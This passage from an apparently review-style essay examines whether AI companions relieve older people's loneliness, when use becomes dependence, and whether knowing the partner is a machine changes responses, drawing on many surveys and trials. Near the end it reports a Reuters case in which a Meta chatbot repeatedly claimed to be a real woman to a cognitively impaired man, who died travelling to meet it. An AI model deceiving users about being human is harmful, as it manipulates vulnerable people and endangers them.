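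The averages are also suspiciously high. Participants averaged 3.94 for loneliness, 4.01 for presence and 4.00 for intention to buy, so the typical viewer agreed that she was lonely, that Jianguo felt present and that she would buy what he recommended. Agreeing with any of the 24 statements raised the score, so people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements would appear lonely, moved and eager to buy. This tendency can't fully explain the links between the measures, because human likeness was only weakly correlated with loneliness (0.24) and similarity (0.16), but it could have inflated the other links.

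Another problem with the strongest link in the table, between emotional appeal and presence, is that the two measures include nearly the same question. One statement about emotional appeal concerned whether the character's care seemed directed at the viewer, and one about presence concerned whether the character seemed to be communicating with the viewer directly.

Viewers who found the characters more lifelike felt more presence, but not reliably more empathy. Zou and Huang suggest that viewers did not have to read emotions from the characters' faces because the characters said outright that they were lonely. This resembles the Ami Chat finding that older people cared more about how close a conversation felt than about how human the chatbot seemed.

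A second analysis looked for combinations of ratings that went with a strong intention to buy. The most stable combination was high emotional appeal and high empathy, whether or not the viewer was lonely. Loneliness was central only in combinations that also included similarity to the character, and it became less important when the researchers changed the settings of the analysis. Loneliness may therefore matter more when the character seems to share the viewer's life.

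The results fit the three-factor theory's prediction about loneliness. They also show that older people can report a good deal of presence and empathy with a character that never answers them, as Horton and Wohl would expect. Zou and Huang could not test Carstensen's theory because they did not measure how much time people thought they had left and included no younger viewers. The study also provides little evidence about attachment, since participants watched for only a few minutes in one sitting and were not asked the next day whether they missed Jianguo. The sample consisted of people who answer online surveys, and only 21 of them were 80 or over.

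### Watching a bond develop

Hwang and colleagues followed users for longer. They first surveyed 303 Americans who used Replika or Character.AI, then invited some of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot called Study Bot, which had no character or backstory. The researchers built it on GPT-4.1, told it to listen and respond as an AI companion, and gave it each person's earlier conversations. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 remained by the fourth. Their average age was 35, much younger than Worrell, and they ranged from 21 to 76.

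Every week, people who thought the bot more capable of thinking, planning and communicating felt more as if they were with a friend. Those who felt this way engaged with it more, and those who engaged more reported stronger attachment. The standardized size of this whole chain of associations was 0.37 in the first week, 0.45 in the third and 0.33 in the fourth. The bot's general human likeness was not a consistent predictor across the four weeks. This suggests what the bot could do in a conversation mattered more than how human it seemed.

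It is less clear that the bond grew. After the first conversation, people were 0.30 points less attached to Study Bot than to their own companion on a seven-point scale. The gap widened to 0.79 in the second week, then narrowed to 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as attachment to the new bot gradually catching up. But the final gap was only 0.06 points smaller than the gap after a single conversation, and some of the people who liked the bot least may have dropped out. People's high initial attachment to Study Bot probably reflects feelings they brought from their own companions.

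It is also unclear whether engagement comes before attachment. Hwang and colleagues related each week's engagement to attachment in the same week, so attachment could be partly causing engagement. To show what strengthens attachment, they would need to test whether engagement in the first week predicts a later rise in attachment. They also recruited only people who already used a companion app and did not include loneliness in their model.

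Sahandi and Banks measured loneliness in 467 British and American adults, with an average age of 38, who used AI socially. They sorted the participants into five groups by how they related to the AI. The most bonded group, 6.5% of the sample, was the least lonely, with an average loneliness score of 2.63 out of 7. The least bonded group averaged 4.05.

This may be consistent with the three-factor theory, even though it looks like the reverse of what the theory predicts. Lonely people may have sought out an AI, bonded with it and felt less lonely by the time they were surveyed. The groups also accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness. To tell whether loneliness leads to a bond, researchers would need to measure it before people first use a companion.

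Two other results are harder to explain with the three-factor theory. Even the most bonded group rated the AI's capacity to feel at only 3.94 out of 7, just below the midpoint, so people can become very close to a machine without being convinced that it feels anything. The theory explains why people see a mind in an object, but attachment may not depend on seeing one. The most bonded users also rated usefulness as a reason for using the AI higher than any other group did (6.95 out of 7). For an older person, the reminder to take a pill and the chat that follows may both be part of the same relationship.

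### Does need replace the cues?

These theories mostly add to the Media Equation. Attachment theory can explain why someone returns to a partner who has comforted them, but not why they would first try confiding in a machine. The Media Equation can explain that, because people tend to answer when a voice asks them a question.

The three-factor theory is less compatible with The Media Equation. If loneliness affects even people's first response, as it may have done in the Shenzhen study, Reeves and Nass were wrong that everyone responds alike, although social cues could still matter.

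The theories can be combined by supposing that cues start the interaction, while need and repeated responsiveness sustain it. This fits the study by Tang and colleagues, in which people greeted an Echo that could not hold a conversation but still saw it mainly as a tool. It also fits Study Bot, which had few human features but prompted some attachment.

This division is probably too simple. A widower who downloads a chatbot because his house is silent wants company before he encounters any social cue from it. Television hosts also keep viewers for years without responding to them.

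Humanlike cues may also continue to matter. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China, about four-fifths of them aged 35 or under. Users who found the AI more humanlike reported more emotional dependence (0.385), even after the researchers accounted for how well it met their psychological needs, which was separately linked to dependence (0.317). But the questions about human likeness also covered how well the AI understood people and responded to their emotions, so they partly measured responsiveness.

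An experiment could separate the effect of a companion's voice and name from the effect of its remembering what people say. Researchers would measure the loneliness of several hundred people over 75 who live alone, then randomly give each person one of four companions. Two would have a warm human voice and a name, and two would have a flat synthetic voice and no name. In each pair, one would remember what the person had said and ask about it later, while the other would give friendly stock replies. After a week and after six months, the researchers would ask people how much they would miss the companion and record how often they turned to it when upset.

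If cues only start the interaction, the warm voice should increase attachment in the first week but have very little effect after six months. By then, people should be much more attached to the companions that remember past conversations, especially if they were lonely at the outset. If cues are enough by themselves to produce attachment, the warm voice should still have its effect at six months, and memory and loneliness should hardly matter. If attachment depends on the familiarity Horton and Wohl describe, people should grow about as fond of the companion with stock replies as of the one that remembers their sister's name.

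## Does an AI companion relieve loneliness, and when does use become dependence?

People can grow fond of an AI companion without becoming less lonely. A man who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may feel better while he talks but be just as lonely at breakfast. Over a year he may become lonelier if he talks to it instead of ringing his son. The evidence that companions relieve loneliness during a conversation is much stronger than the evidence that they change it over weeks or months.

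### Fifteen minutes of relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several short experiments, partly funded by Harvard Business School. In one, the researchers randomly assigned adults with an average age of 41 to different 15-minute activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
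|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human partner, but that partner was a stranger from the same recruitment website, not a friend. With around 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real difference between the two. Sitting alone with no phone made people lonelier, so every other activity looks more effective when compared with it. The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question, but the results held when they included those people.

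In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion called Jessie, but by only 2.1 after one with a formal assistant. It did not fall after a session with a chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt more heard by Jessie (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25) or the limited chatbot (12). Feeling heard seems to matter more than having something to talk to. But only Jessie had a human name, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of caring replies from that of human cues.

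People who have just answered questions about loneliness may guess what the researchers hope to find. To reduce this problem, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation. The average loneliness score was 25.6 for those who talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who used the limited chatbot. So being asked about loneliness beforehand doesn't explain the relief, though some people may still have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

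### Does the relief last?

A drop in loneliness of six or seven points every day would add up to a large reduction if it lasted. De Freitas and colleagues asked some people to spend 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a chatbot that stored details from earlier conversations, and asked others only to report their loneliness once a day. Among those who completed the week, 314 had talked to the chatbot and 362 had not.

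Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during the daily conversation, from 36.6 to 30.7. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each later day. But the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next conversation, or people would have started the later conversations less lonely than the comparison group. Their starting scores averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth.

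Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, whose members only answered questions. It fell by about 1.4 points a day, or 8.5 points between the first day and the seventh. This fall was larger than the average drop during a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. A study that measures loneliness before and after people use a companion, without a comparison group, could therefore report a success even if the companion had no effect.

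Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a longer test of a chatbot against human contact. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). One group texted a fellow student they didn't know, one texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence in a journal.

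Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later.

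Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation may be that some students in the human group felt less lonely because they had found a possible friend on campus, which no chatbot could offer. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

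Trials lasting three or four weeks haven't found lasting relief either. In a randomised trial with 183 people, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. They asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, those who talked to AI also became less satisfied with life, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they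 still enjoyed the conversations.

The increase in loneliness is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small, because the trial had 12,365 participants. With two groups of about 6,000, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The trial also tested the effect of asking people to talk to a chatbot, and people who choose to do so may respond differently. Someone who tells a chatbot about her day only because researchers asked her to may dwell on problems she would otherwise have put aside. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong this kind of rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

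In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, varying whether they used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

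In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for longer than any of these trials did. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries, with an average age of 40, completed at least one of four surveys over 12 months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes. Repeating the survey allowed Folk and Dunn to examine whether loneliness or chatbot use came first.

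Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The second finding, though, relied on a single question about isolation. With a broader, more stable measure of social connection, disconnected people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. The study was also not an experiment, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

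Loneliness draws some people to AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. It is much less certain that companions then make people lonelier, since Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect and Fréget and colleagues found an adverse effect. None of the trials lasting two weeks or more found that a chatbot made people less lonely.

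Nicholas Epley, who helped develop the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, told Osmonbekov that talking with a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person. Jessie's users felt heard, which suggests that feeling heard may be enough to relieve loneliness but not to create a lasting sense of connection.

### Would isolated older people respond differently?

Few of the people in these studies were in Jan Worrell's position. Dunn pointed out that students have many opportunities to socialise, and said that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults. A student who spends an evening with a chatbot could have spent it with other students, but someone who goes several days without seeing anyone may not have that option. The first experiment's comparison with a group that did nothing is unfair for most people, but doing nothing may be fairly close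 to how Worrell spent an afternoon before ElliQ arrived.

Isolated older people can have other options, though. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by phoning them two to five times a week, usually for about ten minutes. A town deciding whether to pay for AI companions needs to know how they compare with calls like these, as well as with no service at all.

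There is little evidence from older people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. Such a decline means little without a comparison group, because people in De Freitas and colleagues' comparison group became less lonely just by answering questions every day. The same problem would affect any before-and-after survey of ElliQ owners. Most of them got the robot free, so gratitude might also make their answers more positive, and those who disliked it might have returned it before the second survey.

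Valerie Jones's three-month trial of the Amazon Echo had only 34 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the average relief from a conversation in the week-long experiment. Any benefit might also have come from video calls with relatives rather than from talking to Alexa. In the eight-week Echo Dot study, 12 of the 13 older participants said their sense of social connection hadn't changed.

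Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Satake and others of conversational agents for older people without cognitive impairment. It found encouraging results, but the studies varied in design and in how well they compared the agents with alternatives. De Freitas and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on chatbots and loneliness, in which older patients with serious mental illness used a simple rule-based chatbot during the pandemic.

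Larger studies could fill the gap. MIT Media Lab's *Investigating how usage of chatbots for social and emotional purposes affects loneliness* describes a one-month study of 225 people aged 65 and over, funded by the Retirement Research Foundation. The project page lists no results, only aims, such as finding out whether chatbots complement human relationships or compete with them. If half of the participants serve as a comparison group, an effect would have to be at least about a quarter of a standard deviation to reach statistical significance.

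The French trial may also help. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes a representative sample of the French population, which should include many people over 65. A separate analysis of those who live alone would be more relevant to Worrell than any result from first-year students.

### The Guangzhou survey

The most detailed figures on older people so far come from Chen and colleagues' survey of 427 people in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company or emotional support. About 84% of these users talked to Doubao. A quarter talked to an AI at least five days a week, and a quarter had help operating the app. The other 259 people were counted as nonusers, though some of them used AI for practical tasks such as finding information.

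The users were less lonely than the nonusers, averaging 5.0 on the UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, compared with 5.9. This was true even though people with smaller social networks were generally lonelier and the users had smaller networks, averaging 14.4 out of 30 on the Lubben scale compared with 16.6. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for network size, age, education, income, health, bereavement and several other circumstances, the gap in loneliness grew from 0.86 points to 1.24.

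The gap was larger for people with fewer contacts. Chen and colleagues' final model gives it as:

difference between users and nonusers = −1.175 + 0.587 × (network score − 15.7) / 5

A negative difference means users are less lonely. At the average network score of 15.7, the second part of the equation is zero, so users are 1.175 points less lonely. The gap shrinks by 0.587 points for every five points above the average.

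For someone with a network score of 12, which is 3.7 below the average, the difference is −1.175 + 0.587 × (−3.7 / 5), or about −1.61. For someone with a score of 20, which is 4.3 above the average, the difference is −1.175 + 0.587 × (4.3 / 5), or −0.67.

| Network score | Predicted loneliness of nonusers | Predicted loneliness of users | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 (−1.93 to −1.29) |
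| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 (−1.43 to −0.86) |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 (−1.04 to −0.31) |

As the score rises from 12 to 20, predicted loneliness falls by 1.3 points for nonusers but by only 0.4 for users. Among people who talked to an AI for company, having few friends and relatives went with only slightly more loneliness. We would expect this if the AI partly made up for missing human company. The pattern held when the researchers left out people who needed help with the app, and when they left out the 29 people who most influenced the result.

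However, the loneliness scale may explain part of the pattern, because well-connected people tend to have low scores already, which leaves less room for a gap between users and nonusers. The equation also describes averages, which may not fit a given person. For a man with a network score of 6, it predicts a difference of −2.31, but if he is content with his one brother and one old friend, he already has the lowest possible loneliness score and no companion could reduce it.

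### Less lonely on average, lonelier when dependent

Chen and colleagues then compared the 168 users with each other. The users averaged 2.69 out of 5 on a four-statement measure of emotional dependence. Loneliness scores were 0.752 points higher for each additional point of dependence (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.01), after adjustment for how often people used AI, their networks and their other circumstances.

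It may seem odd that AI users are less lonely while dependence on AI goes with more loneliness. But an invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a group of nonusers all score 6 for loneliness, and that four users have these scores:

| User | Dependence | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Chan | 2 | 4.25 |
| Mr Ho | 3 | 5.00 |
| Mrs Leung | 4 | 5.75 |
| Mr Wu | 5 | 6.50 |

The users' average loneliness score is about 5.4, which is lower than the nonusers' average. Among the users, however, loneliness rises by 0.75 with each point of dependence, and Mr Wu is lonelier than any nonuser.

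Neither result shows what caused what, because Chen and colleagues surveyed everyone only once. Talking to Doubao may have made people less lonely, or less lonely people may have been more willing to try it. Users were better educated and more confident with smartphones than nonusers. The researchers could adjust for these differences, but not for why people started using it or how lonely they had been beforehand. Anyone who tried a chatbot, felt worse and gave it up more than three months before the survey also counted as a nonuser. This would make the remaining users look less lonely even if the chatbot had helped nobody.

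The size of the gap is another reason for caution. At the average network score, it is about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured immediately after a conversation. Longer trials have found no lasting benefit, so at least some of the gap is probably due to differences between people who choose to use AI for company and those who don't. Older people in Guangzhou may benefit more than the mostly younger participants in those trials, but only a trial with older people could show that.

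The link between loneliness and dependence is just as hard to interpret. A widow might tell the researchers in April that she is lonely and can't settle without Doubao. She may have turned to it because she was lonely, or she may have become lonelier because she talked to it instead of going to her dance group. Depression could also have caused both. Her answers would be the same in each case. Users who had lost someone in the past year were 1.1 points lonelier than other users. Chen and colleagues adjusted for this but did not measure mental health. Asking her the same questions every few months would at least show whether her loneliness or her dependence changed first.

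### When does use become dependence?

No established score separates use from dependence, and frequency of use is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues found that users in Guangzhou who talked to AI more often were not reliably lonelier, whether or not the analysis accounted for dependence. But Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among heavier users, so heavy use may still be a useful warning sign in some groups.

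A dependence score averages four statements, so it can also hide differences that matter. Someone who strongly agrees with one statement and strongly disagrees with the other three scores 2, whether the one statement is about relying on AI to calm down or finding it hard to stop. Turning to a chatbot when upset may be no more worrying than ringing a sister, but being unable to stop is a problem by almost any definition. Chen and colleagues have not validated the statements against an established measure, and they warn against using them for diagnosis. They suggest that community staff instead ask what a person wants from the conversations, whether they find them difficult to end, whether they become distressed when the app is unavailable, and whether the routine leaves room for the contact they want with family and neighbours.

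In their October 2026 study of 666 users of AI companions in China, Liu and colleagues measured what they call problematic emotional dependence with six statements. Some describe widely recognisable problems, such as trying to cut down and failing, or continuing despite knowing that excessive use is harmful. But a contented user might also agree with another of the statements, "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". That statement also resembles one used to measure perceived human likeness, on whether the AI understands the subtle meanings in what people say. This overlap probably exaggerates the link between perceived human likeness and dependence.

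Lonelier users were slightly more dependent in this study (a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.40 in Guangzhou), but the link disappeared once Liu and colleagues accounted for human likeness and for how well the AI met people's psychological needs. Loneliness could still contribute to dependence indirectly, because lonelier people were more likely to feel that the AI met their needs (0.34), and people who felt this were more dependent.

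Liu and colleagues also expected need satisfaction to be more strongly linked to dependence among lonely people, who may have no other way to meet those needs. In the full sample it was. A rise of one standard deviation in need satisfaction went with a rise in dependence of 0.41 standard deviations among lonelier users and 0.23 among less lonely ones. Among users of the five named companion platforms, such as Replika and Xingye, this difference was smaller and could have arisen by chance. The full-sample result depended heavily on the 83 people who mainly used other products.

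The study provides little evidence about older people, because only 51 of its 666 participants were 46 or over. A third of the participants mainly used AI for role play or as a virtual romantic partner, whereas Yu Shumin began by asking Doubao about her symptoms and may become dependent for quite different reasons.

### Do isolated people bear more of the risk?

In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu argue that people with little human support bear most of the risk from AI companions. In the Guangzhou survey, the users with the fewest contacts had the largest advantage over similar nonusers, which seems to count against their claim. But users with smaller networks also tended to be more dependent (a correlation of −0.30). So the people who could gain the most from a companion may also be the most likely to rely on it too heavily.

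A rough calculation shows how much dependence would cancel users' advantage in loneliness. At a network score of 12, users were 1.61 points less lonely than nonusers. Each point of dependence went with 0.752 points more loneliness, so a user with that network score would have to be about 2.1 points (1.61 ÷ 0.752) more dependent than the average user, or about 4.8 out of 5, to be as lonely as a similar nonuser. A better-connected user, with a network score of 20, would lose the advantage at only 0.9 points above average, or about 3.6. The calculation combines two separate models and assumes that dependence matters equally whatever a person's network, so it is only an illustration.

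Other surveys have produced conflicting results about who does worse. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which people with small social networks who used the service for companionship had poor well-being. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with better well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. The results may differ because of the products, the countries or people's reasons for using a companion. Unhappy people with few friends may also be more likely to sign up for Character.AI, in which case their low well-being came before their use of it.

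Zhang, Zhang and Liu could be right about risk even if companions make most isolated people feel better, because the average effect can be good while a few people are seriously harmed. Isolation may also make the same degree of dependence more dangerous. If a woman with three daughters stops going out because she would rather talk to Doubao, one of them will probably notice and visit. A man whose only regular contact is a brother in another city could do the same for months before anyone asked.

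## Does it matter that the user knows no person is there?

The most direct way to test the Media Equation is to keep a conversation partner's words the same and change only whether people think a person or a program produced them. If social responses don't depend on this belief, as Reeves and Nass claimed, people should respond the same way in both cases. Some governments now require AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but these reminders will achieve little if knowing this doesn't change how users respond.

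### A job interview over a loudspeaker

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, put 40 psychology students aged 17 to 23 through a mock job interview. A recorded man's voice asked each student the same ten questions, such as how they had adjusted to their first year of college. The researchers distorted the recording so that it could pass for either a person on a poor internet connection or a speech program. They told half the students that the interviewer was a person in another laboratory and the other half that the interviewer was an artificially intelligent computer. At the end, half of each group heard that they had got the job and half that they hadn't. A hidden camera filmed the interviews.

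Students who had been told to expect a human interviewer smiled during 13% of the questions, compared with 8% for the others. They were also more likely to add something when a silence followed their answer (47% of questions against 28%). But they didn't rate the "human" as nicer, more sociable or more competent, and both groups reported similar emotions afterwards. Getting the job made students more excited and made them like the interviewer more, whether or not they thought the interviewer was human.

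This result is awkward for the Media Equation because the label changed people's behaviour, the kind of evidence Reeves and Nass trusted most. The study found no difference in people's opinions, but the sample was too small to rule one out. There may be a sensible reason for the silences, since a person waiting on the line might want to hear more and a program presumably wouldn't. Many students also doubted the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the interviewer's supposed identity averaged 0.90 in the computer group but only 0.35 in the human group, which probably made the label's effect look smaller than it was.

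### Feeling heard and feeling close

An older person who confides in a chatbot wants to feel heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They separately varied whether people believed the reply came from a person or from AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but believing a reply came from AI made them feel less heard, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. According to Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who knew the true source felt equally heard by the AI and by a person.

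*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had written them. In the first study, 725 people with an average age of 28 described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. Those who thought it came from another participant rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who thought it came from AI.

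In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025), a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated this study with 272 people whose median age was 46.5. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.47 standard deviations. People who were told that an AI had replied rated the reply as less empathic than the other group did, but still gave it more than 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

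The label also matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. In one study by Rubin and colleagues, the AI wrote replies that emphasised understanding a feeling, sharing it, or caring about the person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that people rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated the sharing and caring replies higher when they thought a person had written them. People apparently find it easier to accept that an AI understands a feeling than that it shares the feeling or cares about them.

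Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, came nearest to studying the start of a relationship. Their participants were 492 German university students aged 18 to 35, of whom 334 took part in the comparison between partners labelled human and partners labelled AI. Each student answered eight personal questions, on subjects such as their most treasured memory, and after each one read a partner's answer to the same question. Some of the partners' answers came from real students and others from a language model playing fictional students. The researchers had prepared all these answers in advance, so they could show the same ones to people who believed the partner was human and to people who believed it was an AI.

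Participants then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. The average was 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human and 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. During the conversation, closeness had grown almost as much with a partner believed to be an AI (1.03 points) as with one believed to be human (1.21 points). Subtracting these increases shows that the groups already differed by about 0.27 points, over half of the final gap, before the personal questions began, when they knew little more than the partner's name, age, home and subject of study.

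Participants also put less effort into talking to an AI, writing 182 words on average, compared with 198 to a supposed human. The share of words about themselves, their feelings and other people was the same. The study's design may exaggerate the effect of the label, because anyone who knew that the partner was an AI also knew that its treasured memory was invented. That would not be a problem when ElliQ asks Jan Worrell about her own day.

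### What the AI label changes

Not every experiment has found a clear effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people with an average age of 37 to rate advice written for someone facing a break-up. They preferred the AI's advice to human advice, however it was labelled. An AI label lowered ratings slightly, but none of its effects met the strict threshold the researchers had set (p < 0.01), though its effect on ratings of overall quality (p = 0.038) would have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

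The table compares the sizes of these effects. Those for the interview, closeness and break-up advice are calculated from the published averages.

| Response | Reduction when people believed the partner or author was AI, in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Filling silences | 0.9 | Aharoni and Fridlund |
| Smiling | 0.7 | Aharoni and Fridlund |
| Finding a reply to oneself empathic | 0.34 and 0.47 | Rubin and colleagues; Zhao |
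| Feeling close after personal questions | 0.24 | Kleinert and colleagues |
| Approving of advice to someone else | About 0.15 (not significant) | Festor and colleagues |

The first two figures come from only 40 people and are probably too high. The difference between the third row and the last may be more informative, since it suggests that the label matters more when people receive sympathy for their own trouble than when they read sympathy for a stranger's. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also studied onlookers, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line volunteers even when they knew which replies came from AI. Onlookers are judging the writing, while the person with the trouble may also want somebody to care about it.

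Other responses change little when people are told that an AI is involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found advice labelled as AI less empathic and less reliable (by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations) but just as easy to understand. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. The benefits of confiding may also be similar. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study of 98 people by Ho and colleagues, in which those who opened up to a supposed chatbot gained as much as those who opened up to a supposed person.

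Many people still prefer a person when they have a choice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this pattern. In one of the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, 40% of people said they would wait up to two years for a human reply, according to Nautilus, though they might not actually wait that long. Some chose to wait for a human who would only read what they had written. An isolated widow may also prefer a person but have no one available.

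These results count against the strong version of the Media Equation, in which belief makes no difference. They fit well with a weaker version, in which people respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is, because closeness grew and replies comforted people under both labels. But each experiment lasted a single session, so none measured attachment, and none was designed to compare older adults with younger ones. An 80-year-old might care more about the label than a student does because they have had a lifetime of human conversation, or less because they have fewer people to compare the machine with.

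### When people cannot hold on to the knowledge

A label can only work if people understand and remember it. Someone with dementia may understand at breakfast that the voice in the living room is a machine and be unsure by lunchtime. A stroke can also damage memory and judgement. For these users, it also matters what the machine tells them when they are unsure.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had lasting cognitive problems after a stroke nearly a decade earlier, and had recently got lost walking in his neighbourhood. Reuters reported in August 2025 that he had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York City. One evening in March 2025 he set out with a suitcase to catch a train, although his wife had tried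 to stop him. He fell in the dark near a car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

The chat carried a notice at the top that AI had generated the messages, but Reuters found that it soon scrolled out of sight. Wongbandue's daughter thought that if the chatbot had not said it was real, he would probably not have believed someone was waiting for him.

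The chatbot appears to have persuaded him that it was a real woman, and he did what many people might do if a woman invited them to visit. The Media Equation isn't needed to explain why he set out. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it is evidence that a written notice may fail when the chatbot contradicts it in the same conversation.

### Is the comfort a deception?

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robot companions for older people depend on deception even when they make their owners happy. People want others to care about them, and a robot does not care. If a woman feels better because her robot seems fond of her, she feels better because of something false. On this view she can be happy and still be worse off than she thinks, like a man whose friends secretly despise him. Robert Sparrow had earlier argued that people also have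 a weak duty to see the world as it is.

One reply is that people can enjoy something they know is fiction. Readers can cry over a character in a novel without believing the character ever lived, and nobody thinks the novelist has deceived them. Worrell might enjoy ElliQ's company in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people can treat a chatbot this way. In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) discuss a study by De Angeli and Brahnam of people who insulted a chatbot called Jabberwacky. Users insulted it more often and more aggressively than people insult each other, and the researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. People seemed to treat the chatbot as something between an object and a human. But insulting a machine for fun is very different from confiding in it. Lima and Morisseau also point out that companies don't release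 the conversations that would show what users think they are doing.

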